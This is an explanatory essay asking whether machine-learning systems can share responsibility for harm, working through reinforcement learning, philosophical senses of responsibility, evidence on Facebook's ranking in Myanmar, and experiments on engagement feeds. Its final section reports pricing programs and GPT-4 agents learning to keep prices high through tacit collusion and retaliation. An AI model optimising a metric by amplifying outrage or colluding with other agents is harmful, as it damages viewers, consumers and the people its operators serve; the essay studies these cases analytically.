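# Can a machine-learning system bear responsibility for harm it learned to cause by trial and error?

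## Learning from a metric, and what "responsible" can mean

A machine-learning system trained to raise a number, such as clicks or profit, may learn to do so in a harmful way that nobody asked for. Can the system then bear part of the responsibility for the harm, or does all of it belong to the people who chose the number, built the system and kept it running? The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the best-known answer, that Facebook's algorithms share the blame for violence in Myanmar. The question also applies to other systems, and it is hard to discuss without understanding how they learn and what "responsible" means.

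### How a feed learns to show outrage

A system's metric is the number it has to raise. To learn by trial and error, the system tries an action and receives a reward, a signal computed from the metric that scores that action. It uses the reward to correct a running estimate of how well actions of that kind do, then takes the better-scoring actions more often. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning. The learner has to try actions to find good ones, because the reward scores only the action taken and doesn't show what the right action would have been.

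A hypothetical social media feed can show two kinds of post, calm and outraged. Its metric is engagement, the percentage of viewers who like, share or comment on what they see. Calm posts get 4% engagement and outraged posts get 6%. The software starts with a blank estimate of each rate and shows each kind of post half the time.

Every showing produces a reward r, which is 1 if the viewer engages and 0 if not. Write Q for the estimate for that kind of post, and n for the number of times the feed has shown that kind, the latest time included. The update is

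Q ← Q + (r − Q)/n

The new estimate is the old one plus a fraction of the error. Suppose 2 of the first 49 viewers of outraged posts engaged, so Q is 0.041. If the 50th viewer engages, the error is 1 − 0.041. Adding a fiftieth of that, about 0.019, raises Q to 0.060, which is 3 out of 50. The formula therefore keeps an average without storing each viewer's response. Engineers often replace 1/n with a fixed fraction, so that recent viewers count for more and the estimate can follow changing tastes.

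Early estimates are poor. After 100 showings of each kind, calm posts would be ahead by luck in roughly one run out of five. After 1,000 showings of each, calm posts have collected about 40 engagements and outraged posts about 60, and the order is wrong in only about one run in fifty. If the system then shows the best-scoring kind 90% of the time and picks a kind at random otherwise, outraged posts fill 95% of the feed, because half of the random picks are also outraged posts. Engagement rises from 5.0%, when the two kinds had equal shares, to 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 4%, or 5.9%.

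The random tenth is exploration. Each random showing of a calm post loses a little engagement, but a system that never explores can get stuck on whatever did well in its first few tries. On one standard set of 2,000 random problems with ten options each, a rule that always took the option with the best score so far found the best one in only about a third of the problems. Exploration is also how the system first tries a pattern that nobody had in mind.

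Nothing in this rule refers to outrage or harm, and the software could store the two kinds of post as "1" and "2". It receives only a one or a zero each time it shows a post, so the calculation leaves out whatever the posts do to viewers after they put the phone down. If calm posts had been the ones with 6%, the same code would have filled the feed with them.

Real feeds are far larger but work in a similar way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes engagement prediction as the core of almost every feed's algorithm. The system estimates how likely a user is to engage with each post it could show, then ranks the posts roughly in that order. Companies also have other goals, such as revenue and whether people come back next month, but unlike engagement, these give no feedback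 on a single post at a single moment. (Real engagement rates are lower than the invented figures. Narayanan puts them below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.) No one has to sort the posts into kinds first. Some methods infer hidden attributes of the posts only from the record of who engaged with what, and label those attributes with meaningless code numbers. One of them could amount to outrage without any person having defined it.

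In 2010, by contrast, Facebook ordered its feed by a programmed formula called EdgeRank, in which engineers set by hand how much a photo should count relative to text. If the feed then showed too many photos, someone could identify the weight and the person who had set it. Machine learning later took over most of that work. Under the "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018, the system learned how likely each user was to like, share or comment on each item. People set the value of each kind of interaction and added a preference for posts from friends and family. They first made a reshare worth 30 times as much as a like, then cut its weight to 1.5 in 2020. People had chosen what EdgeRank favoured, but with the later formula they mostly chose what would count as success. Apart from the preference for friends and family, what the feed favoured resulted from that choice and users' behaviour.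 Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of such systems, though he admits this is debatable.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn from rewards. *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on the simplest form of trial-and-error learning, lists them as a recent application alongside the older one of placing ads. But a language model differs from a simple ranker in ways that bear on responsibility. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Its developers then have it write answers and score them using human ratings, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. If an answer scores above average, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar answers more likely, and if it scores below average, less likely.

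The feed had two possible actions, and its developers had written down both, whereas a language model can produce any text. The same billions of internal numbers produce all of the model's answers, so a habit that was rewarded in one task can appear in another. The feed's policy could be written in a few lines, but nobody can simply read a language model's policy off its numbers. Unlike the feed, a language model can also describe the harm that a pattern would do, because it has learned from human writing, which is full of talk about cruelty and blame. That difference matters on any view that ties responsibility to a grasp of reasons.

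### Developer, manager, user and system

The developers of the invented feed are the people who build and train it. They wrote the update formula and chose the 90% and 10% figures. The managers choose the metric and decide whether the feed goes live and stays live. In a small firm one person may do both jobs, but the decisions are still separate. A user is a person or firm that puts the deployed system to use, such as a local newspaper that licenses the feed for its website. The people who scroll through the feed are users in the everyday sense, but they are called viewers here because they did not put it to use on anyone. Their clicks supply every reward. The system is the trained software.

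The manager's choice of metric has large effects. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos until 2012 by how likely people were to click on them. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails became widespread, and the company switched to expected watch time. Managers can also choose metrics other than engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examined a feed of tweets and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but may have strengthened echo chambers. The managers of the invented feed could have asked viewers what they wanted to see more of and included the answers in r.

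The managers, the viewers who engaged with the outraged posts, and the people who wrote those posts all helped cause the harm. Narayanan objects to blaming either "the algorithm" or "the users" alone for what a platform does, since most of the effects people complain about arise from the two together.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* examines in detail. The captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers because that is his job. He drinks, and he is responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors find him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. The courts hold him responsible and make him pay. He insists that the winter storms were responsible. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.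 Role responsibility looks forward, to what a person ought to take care of, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as "prospective" responsibility. It will matter for managers, who have duties. But the dispute about learning systems is mostly about harm already done, and for that we need to separate five senses of the word.

**Causal responsibility** means having made a difference to the outcome, with no judgement of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion, but whether anyone may blame them is a separate question. Outcomes also tend to have several causes. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford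 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and perhaps none of these would have killed anyone without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

**Attributability** is the sense of responsibility in which an act shows something about the agent that others can judge good or bad. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished this sense in 1996. As Levy explains Watson's idea in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, the act expresses who the person is and where she stands on questions of value. The fitting reactions are admiration and disdain. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, gives the example of a normally considerate partner who snaps at you after weeks of pressure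 at work. You may be hurt, but disdain would be out of place because the outburst does not reflect what your partner stands for.

An agent is responsible in the sense of **accountability** when others may fairly blame it, sanction it or demand that it put things right. Watson distinguished this from attributability because sanctions raise a question of fairness that judgements of character do not. Someone may act from cruel values that are entirely her own. If she grew up in conditions that made it overwhelmingly hard to learn any respect for other people, the cruelty is still hers, but it may be unfair to blame or punish her fully for it.

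An agent is responsible in the sense of **answerability** when others can sensibly ask it to explain and justify what it did. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith, 2012) is the clearest guide to this sense. Nobody is answerable for their height or their heartbeat. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can sensibly expect an explanation, perhaps a genetic one, but not a justification, because a person's height does not rest on any judgement they made. Explaining how something came about is therefore not enough to answer for it in this sense.

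**Liability** is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. It may exist without moral fault.

Philosophers disagree about whether the three moral senses are distinct. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs all three, and Smith wrote her paper, under the same main title, to deny it. Shoemaker gives two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, Martha hints before every anniversary at the present she would like, but George always misses the hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that he is answerable for both, and that the affairs are simply worse. If Martha finally lost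 her temper about the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so it is hard to see how his kind of responsibility could have changed.

That reply answers the example well, but it works less well against the other half of Shoemaker's case, which concerns attitudes that seem to belong to a person without resting on any reasons. A mother may be unable to stop loving a son who turned out to be a serial killer, even though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker counts the love as attributable to her, though she has no justification for it. Smith suspects that the love does rest on reasons, such as a shared history, but concedes that she cannot prove it.

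The outcome of this dispute determines whether an agent can be responsible in one sense but not in others. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' summary of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, it can, because an agent may have one kind of will and lack another. If Smith is right, anything that cannot answer for its conduct is not morally responsible at all.

### A broken greenhouse

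A storm could destroy a greenhouse. So could a toddler throwing a stone, a dog chasing a cat, or a delivery company's employee backing a van into it while texting. The company itself could also be to blame, if it set schedules so tight that its drivers have no time to look behind them.

| | Causal responsibility | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
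| Storm | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Toddler | Yes | Hardly | Barely | No | Rarely; a careless parent may have to pay |
| Dog | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No; the owner often pays |
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and usually the employer as well |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | Disputed | Yes, through people who speak for it | Disputed | Yes |

The storm is the easy case. It made all the difference, and there is nobody to be angry with.

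Tollon explains that punishing a toddler is not a form of accountability, though it looks like one, because parents punish to help the child's moral development and not because the child deserves to suffer. They are taking what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, treating the child as a being to manage or train. People take the same attitude to dogs, but they also call some dogs vicious, which sounds like a judgment of character. Someone who follows Shoemaker might allow such a dog a little attributability. On Smith's view, "vicious" can only be an unwelcome description of a dog, like "smelly", because nobody can ask a dog to defend its opinions.

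The employee is responsible in every sense, unless something excuses him. An excuse points to the circumstances and does not question whether the person is a responsible agent. Tollon gives the example of a passenger who spills coffee on her neighbour because the plane hit turbulence. If she had smirked and poured it, the neighbour would have reason to resent her. The toddler is exempt and so needs no excuse, because it is not yet the kind of agent from whom anyone can demand better. Even a good excuse does not always clear a person completely. Tollon borrows from Bernard Williams the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, yet most people would think it strange if he felt nothing and drove on.

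The company is harder to classify. Watson wrote that "an individual (or group)" can be responsible to others, and *Holding others responsible* starts from that remark. A delivery company has policies that express priorities, people who can give its reasons, and money to pay for broken glass, but it has no feelings to hurt and no body to lock up. Philosophers have not settled whether blaming the company adds anything to blaming the people who drew up the schedules. Courts regularly make companies pay even though that question is open, so a verdict of liability alone doesn't show that a company is responsible in any of the moral senses.

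### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually apply two conditions when they ask whether an agent deserves praise or blame for an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the agent acted with enough freedom. The knowledge condition requires that the agent was aware enough of the act and its consequences to be properly held accountable for them.

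Either condition can fail in the van example. If the brakes gave out without warning, the driver lacked control. If the owner put up the greenhouse overnight, behind a hedge, in the spot where vans always turn, the driver had control but could not have known it was there. The driver who was texting also did not know the greenhouse was there, but he would have known if he had looked, so his ignorance does not excuse him. Neither condition is needed for causal responsibility or, in some cases, for liability.

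Both conditions have complications. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt used a now well-known example to challenge the natural-seeming idea that control requires being able to do otherwise. Jones is considering an act that Black wants him to perform, and Black will interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones does not waver, so Black does not interfere. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own reasons. Critics have challenged the example, mainly over how Black could know in advance what Jones would do. But it shifted much of the debate from the alternatives an agent had to the process that produced the act, especially whether that process can respond to reasons.

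Philosophers also disagree somewhat about how many conditions responsibility has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* reports that some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, and that a few deny it is a separate requirement. The encyclopedia's entry on computing lists three conditions instead of two: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The two lists largely overlap, but the longer one makes the causal condition explicit.

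The knowledge condition also changes over time. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, on the internet when worms were still new. It multiplied much faster than he had expected. Perhaps he could not have foreseen that, and at the time people could argue about whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse from a programmer who did the same thing today.

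## The claim that Facebook's algorithms share the blame for violence in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began driving the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of northern Rakhine State. Soldiers killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 people, over 80% of the Rohingya in the area, fled to Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). The army had also cracked down in 2016, after Rohingya militants attacked border posts. In those years Facebook in Myanmar was full of posts that described the Rohingya as invaders and Muslims as dogs.

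Yuval Noah Harari discusses the case in chapter 6 of *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. Facebook's ranking algorithms made a difference to the violence of 2016–17.
2. Facebook's managers asked the algorithms only for more engagement. Nobody ordered them to promote outrage.
3. The algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage creates engagement, and decided to promote it.
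4. Deciding takes intelligence, the ability to attain goals. It does not take consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain or hatred.
5. Whatever decides on a harmful course bears part of the blame for the harm.

Harari concludes that the algorithms are partly, but not mostly, to blame. He puts the greatest share on people such as the army's leaders and Wirathu, a Buddhist monk who preached against Muslims. He also blames the Facebook engineers and executives who built the algorithms and failed to restrain them. But he thinks the conclusion matters "even if we assign just 1 percent" of the blame to the software, because no earlier ethnic cleansing was even partly the fault of decisions by a nonhuman intelligence. It is unclear what such a percentage would measure.

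Harari argues that Facebook's algorithms share the blame because they chose which posts to promote, as a newspaper editor chooses the front page. An obvious objection is that Facebook was a tool, and nobody blames the printing press for a hateful pamphlet. Facebook (2018) also described itself as a tool when it admitted that "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence. Harari answers that a printing press doesn't select what it prints. The algorithms did select, and they had other material to promote. For example, an abbot named Vithuddha sheltered Muslims from a mob and told the rioters they would have to kill him as well. In the contest for attention between men like Vithuddha and men like the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu, Harari writes, "the algorithms were the kingmakers". Some readers may object that people wrote the code and set the business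 model. Harari responds by comparing the algorithms to a soldier, who still makes decisions despite being shaped by genes and commanded by officers.

Someone could accept most of this argument without blaming software. Amnesty assigns the algorithms a large role in the violence and concludes that the company owes the Rohingya a remedy. Harari's further conclusion, that the algorithms share the blame, depends on premises 4 and 5. Those premises concern what deciding and blame require, which no evidence from Myanmar could settle. The first three premises are factual claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

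### Whether the ranking made a difference

Premise 1 is harder to establish than it looks, because Harari has to show that the ranking made the violence more likely or worse. Hateful posts could have helped cause the violence without the ranking promoting them, since people also passed them on by hand. The ranking could also have shown the posts to more people without changing anything the army did.

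Facebook had wide reach in Myanmar. The price of a SIM card fell from the equivalent of $2,000 in 2009 to $1.50 in 2014, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*. Most phones came with Facebook already installed. By 2018 the country had about 20 million internet users and the same number of Facebook users, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). But hatred also spread through Buddhist temples, YouTube, speeches by officers and politicians, and anonymous messages that people sent by Bluetooth in cafes, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*.

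A United Nations fact-finding mission investigated the violence and reported in 2018. In March that year, its chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role", TIME reported. The mission used milder language in its main report to the UN Human Rights Council. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and said there still needed to be an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. In its longer account, the Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), the mission had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had raised tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence. It called the link between hate speech and real acts "more than circumstantial".

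The UN mission's findings are about posts. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, later told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. The findings support the claim that hatred on Facebook contributed to the violence, but they don't address whether the algorithms' ranking of posts also contributed.

The assessment by BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, also leaves the role of Facebook's ranking unclear. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice in 2018 and consulted around 60 people. They concluded that posts "have been linked to offline violence" but that the relationship between posts and harm was "not fully understood". They also warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses, mainly because attention to the company might let the government and the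 army escape blame. BSR recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which suggests that nobody had a good answer a year after the violence.

BSR observed that most people in Myanmar shared posts by copying and pasting the text and seldom used the "share" button. Facebook's ranking still determined how high the copy appeared in other people's feeds, but a person had posted it, which complicates the picture of the algorithm as an editor. Private messages bypassed the ranking altogether. In September 2017, two chain messages circulated, one warning Buddhists of an attack by Muslims and the other warning Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Mobs then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns.

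Amnesty examined the algorithms using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, along with interviews with refugees, activists and aid workers. Its most striking figure comes from a November 2020 document, in which Facebook found that over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu came from "chaining", where the system automatically plays another video when one ends. Wirathu had supposedly been off the platform since 2018. This is direct evidence that Facebook's software promoted anti-Muslim propaganda in Myanmar, but it dates from three years after the expulsions and concerns a video feature whose importance in 2017 is unknown.

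For the relevant years, Amnesty relies mainly on witnesses. An aid worker who lived in Myanmar from 2013 to 2018 remembered that the comments with the most reactions appeared first, that angry reactions seemed to do best, and that nobody calling for peace showed up in the feed. In 2014, after deadly riots in Mandalay, activists and Facebook released a set of "flower speech" stickers, which users could put on hateful posts as a protest. The academic Matt Schissler, who was in touch with Facebook at the time, said that the algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it to more people. If Schissler was right, Facebook's ranking was already spreading hatred in Myanmar three years before the expulsions.

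Amnesty concludes that the algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement. That is probably true, but Amnesty had no measurement of how many more people saw such posts because of engagement ranking, and no evidence linking those extra views to the killings. David Yanagizawa looked for this kind of evidence in a study of the Rwandan genocide. He compared villages that could pick up an extremist radio station with villages that could not, and found 65–77% more killings where the signal reached. Nobody has found a similar comparison for Facebook's feed in Myanmar.

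The army's role makes it even harder to link Facebook's ranking to the violence. The UN mission named the army as the main perpetrator and found that it had orchestrated even the attacks by civilians in Rakhine. Soldiers under orders did not need Facebook to prompt them to attack. If the ranking made a difference, it was more likely by building public support. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked in Myanmar at the time, thinks it is difficult to tie the events of 2017 to individual posts, but points out that the public overwhelmingly backed the operation after years of such stories on Facebook. The ranking could plausibly have contributed in this way, and it bears some causal responsibility if it widened the audience for those stories. But we can only guess how much of the support the ranking created, and whether the generals would have held back without it.

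### What the managers asked for

Harari has better support for the second half of premise 2. Nobody has produced an order to promote outrage, and Amnesty, one of the company's harshest critics, does not allege that there was one.

Facebook's managers also had rules against hate speech, so the claim that they asked only for engagement is too simple. But they barely enforced those rules in Burmese. In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country, working from Dublin. A Rohingya teacher told Amnesty that he had reported posts more than 100 times from 2014 onwards without result. The UN mission itself four times reported a post attacking a man who had allegedly cooperated with the mission. Commenters under the post called for his death, but each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule.

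Managers also rewarded engagement outside the ranking through Instant Articles, a programme that reached Myanmar in 2016 and paid publishers according to the clicks and views their articles received. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate news media. By 2017 only two were, and by 2018 none were. Clickbait sites had replaced them, many with stories of weapons hidden in mosques. In 2017 the algorithm was therefore choosing from a supply of Burmese posts that Facebook had paid people to make more sensational. The company also sold advertising to the army, including promotion for the page of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing.

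Harari writes that the executives in California bore the Rohingya no ill will and barely knew they existed. The part about ill will seems fair. The rest is hard to square with Amnesty's list of warnings:

- In November 2012 the activist Htaike Htaike Aung raised hate speech in Myanmar with Facebook's director of global public policy.
- In November 2013 the journalist Aela Callan took the problem to a vice-president at the company's headquarters.
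- In March 2015 Schissler gave a presentation there. At lunch an employee asked whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and Schissler said yes.
- In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Myanmar, told staff that Facebook risked becoming what radio had been in Rwanda. Madden repeated the warning in January 2017.

Most of these warnings were about hateful posts and slow moderation, not ranking, though Madden says the activists had pointed out how fast dangerous posts went viral. Facebook also had evidence about its recommendations. In 2016 its researchers studied extremist groups on the platform in Germany and attributed 64% of the times people joined these groups to Facebook's own suggestions. By the end of that year, some people at Facebook knew that Myanmar was dangerous and some knew that the software helped extremists grow. Amnesty doesn't show that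 they were the same people, but a company that large is supposed to have ways of connecting these facts.

Facebook's failure to act was still not an order, so premise 2 holds in its narrow form. But "nobody ordered it" suggests that the harm surprised the company, and by 2017 Facebook had little excuse for not expecting it.

### What the system learned and what people set

Premise 3 depends on how the feed worked in 2016 and 2017, after the hand-built EdgeRank formula and before the "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018. The 2018 formula is the best documented, but it came too late to explain the expulsions. By 2016, though, the feed already used learned predictions and weights that people chose, as the 2018 formula did.

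At least one of those choices concerned anger. In the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to show that from 2017 Facebook valued an emoji reaction, including the angry face, at five times a like. Suppose the system predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a cooking video, and a 3% chance that the same user will react angrily to a rumour about Muslims. If each response is worth one point, the video scores 0.10 and the rumour 0.03, so the video ranks first. If an angry face is worth five points, the rumour scores 0.15 and ranks first. The software learned both percentages, but the rumour ranks first because people chose a weight of five. If the chance of an angry reaction had been 12%, the rumour would have ranked first at either weight, and it would be fairer to attribute the ranking to what the software learned.

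Nobody outside the company can say which case was more common in Myanmar, and the feed combined many more than two predictions. But Harari's account, in which managers set a goal and algorithms find a way to reach it, leaves out the people who were adjusting how the algorithms pursued it.

A model can learn to predict users' reactions from records of their past behaviour, without a trial-and-error process that tests whether outrage gets a response. The feed then shows the posts with high scores, users respond, and the next round of training includes their responses. This loop has much the same effect as the trial-and-error rule in the simple feed with two kinds of post.

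Facebook also ran its own trials. Platforms test a new version of their ranking on some users, and employees compare the results with everyone else's and keep the versions that bring people back. People who posted were learning too. Rio found that the army and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist group, regularly used clickbait headlines, asked for likes and tagged many accounts, apparently to get more distribution from the feed. Outrage could therefore have risen in Myanmar because the model learned to promote it, because staff kept the versions of the model that favoured it, or because propagandists worked out what the model promoted. Probably all three happened, and premise 3 describes only the first. Premise 4 covers whether "decided" is the right word for the model's part in this.

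### Experiments on engagement ranking

Nobody measured the effect of Facebook's ranking in Myanmar, so the best evidence that such systems favour outrage comes from elsewhere. The most direct test is the Twitter audit that Smitha Milli and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated both sets in mixed order. Because the second set already reflected whom people had chosen to follow, the difference between the sets was a fair estimate of what the ranking added.

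The ranked tweets expressed a good deal more anger than those in the unranked feed, scoring 0.47 standard deviations higher. The standard deviation here measures how widely the ratings in the unranked feed were spread. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were each 0.24 higher in the ranked tweets. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). The pattern held when the researchers had a language model, GPT-4, rate the tweets.

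The audit is good evidence that a real engagement-based system can favour angry content more than users ask for. But it tested the whole system, so it cannot separate the effect of what the model learned from the effect of the weights Twitter's staff chose. It also covered only one period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Results conflict on whether anger in the feed changes people in lasting ways. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that switched some American users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed around the 2020 election. The change reduced uncivil posts on Facebook, as Harari would expect. Contrary to what he would expect, people on both platforms saw more material from untrustworthy sources. After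 up to three months, the researchers found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party.

Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) reported one of them in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, a browser extension moved posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warmer when they saw less of this content and colder when they saw more. The change was small, but the experiment was short.

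In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not shift back, apparently because they kept following activist accounts they had found through it. Dislike of the other party didn't change significantly in either direction. The asymmetry in users' positions on issues may help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect, since switching an algorithm off for three months doesn't undo its effects from previous years.

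Research on YouTube gives reason to be cautious about all of this. Harari says that YouTube's algorithms, aimed at a billion hours of viewing a day, similarly learned that outrage keeps people watching. Many people suspected that the site's recommendations led viewers step by step to extremist videos. Later studies found that viewers often reached these videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were already looking for such material.

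Myanmar differed from all these settings, mostly in ways that suggest a larger effect. The participants in the experiments were Americans with plenty of other news sources. Many people in Myanmar had just come online, had little practice judging what they read there, and got most of their news from Facebook. They also used the feed for years, long enough for it to change what people wrote as well as what they read. However, the experiments measured answers to survey questions, and people can feel colder towards the other party without coming close to burning a village.

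Language probably made things worse. The ranking system could identify the posts that held the attention of Burmese readers from their reactions alone, but removing hate speech required staff or software able to read Burmese, and Facebook had very little of either. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, it found only 13% before anyone reported it, according to BSR.

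## Harmful behaviour that systems have learned by optimising a metric

Outsiders never saw Facebook's model at work in Myanmar, and staff kept adjusting the weights around it. Researchers can see more when they choose the metric themselves and record what a system does to raise it. Several groups have done this since 2020 with pricing programs, chatbots and coding models.

Some of the systems learned the harmful behaviour in training, which changes the numbers stored in the system, so the behaviour carries over to later tasks. Others were language models that had already been trained and whose stored numbers stayed fixed. They worked out the behaviour during a single task, from the instructions and other text they were given. This difference matters for responsibility because developers control the training, while the text often comes from whoever gives the model the task.

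### Pricing programs that kept prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers, each run by its own program. Each program's metric was its seller's long-run profit, which the researchers chose as the obvious aim of a real firm. In every period, each program picked one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level, where neither seller could earn more that period by changing its own price, to just above what a monopolist would charge. The programs received the previous period's prices but could not exchange messages. They started with no information about the market and no instruction to cooperate.

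They used a method called Q-learning, which extends the update rule of the simple feed with two kinds of post. It keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, that makes 3,375 estimates. It also counts later rewards:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the profit from charging price a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. The "max" term is the highest estimate for any price a′ in s′. The program corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction α of the error, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts.

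Future profits affect whether a price cut is worthwhile, because a rival can retaliate. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 this week, but if the rival retaliates, the first seller might earn only 5, 7 and 9 in the next three weeks, for a total of 35 instead of 40. A program that maximises only this week's profit will cut its price, while one that gives later weeks almost equal weight will not.

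Calvano's programs began by choosing at random and explored less over time. With middling settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle. By then their profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They had also learned to retaliate. After one program cut its price, prices stayed low for a while and then gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16%, not much more than the coarse price steps alone could produce. So the high prices depended on the prospect of retaliation and were not just the result of programs failing to learn.

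The effects of pricing algorithms are harder to measure in real markets. In Germany, pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In an earlier summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the same researchers, put the average rise at about 15%, and at almost 40% in the small markets where every station had adopted. Stations in those markets had also become quicker to respond to a rival's price cut with one of their own.

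That looks much like the simulation, but nobody outside the firms saw the software. Neighbouring stations may have bought the same product, which could coordinate their prices without learning to retaliate. The timing also fits the simulation poorly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German margins rose over a couple of years, while Calvano's programs would have needed the equivalent of dozens of years. Commercial software starts from past sales data, which may explain some of the gap. Economists also disagree about how much market evidence there is. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls it "now substantial", while *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) calls direct evidence "still scarce".

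Not every learning program ends up with high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where both sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Of the 28 pairings, which included each method against a copy of itself, 25 ended near the competitive price. Two of the three exceptions involved a method called UCB.

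Language models can reach high prices much faster, because they need no training on the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two simulated sellers, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each copy received the recent prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level and profits were close to a monopolist's. When the instructions also encouraged aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

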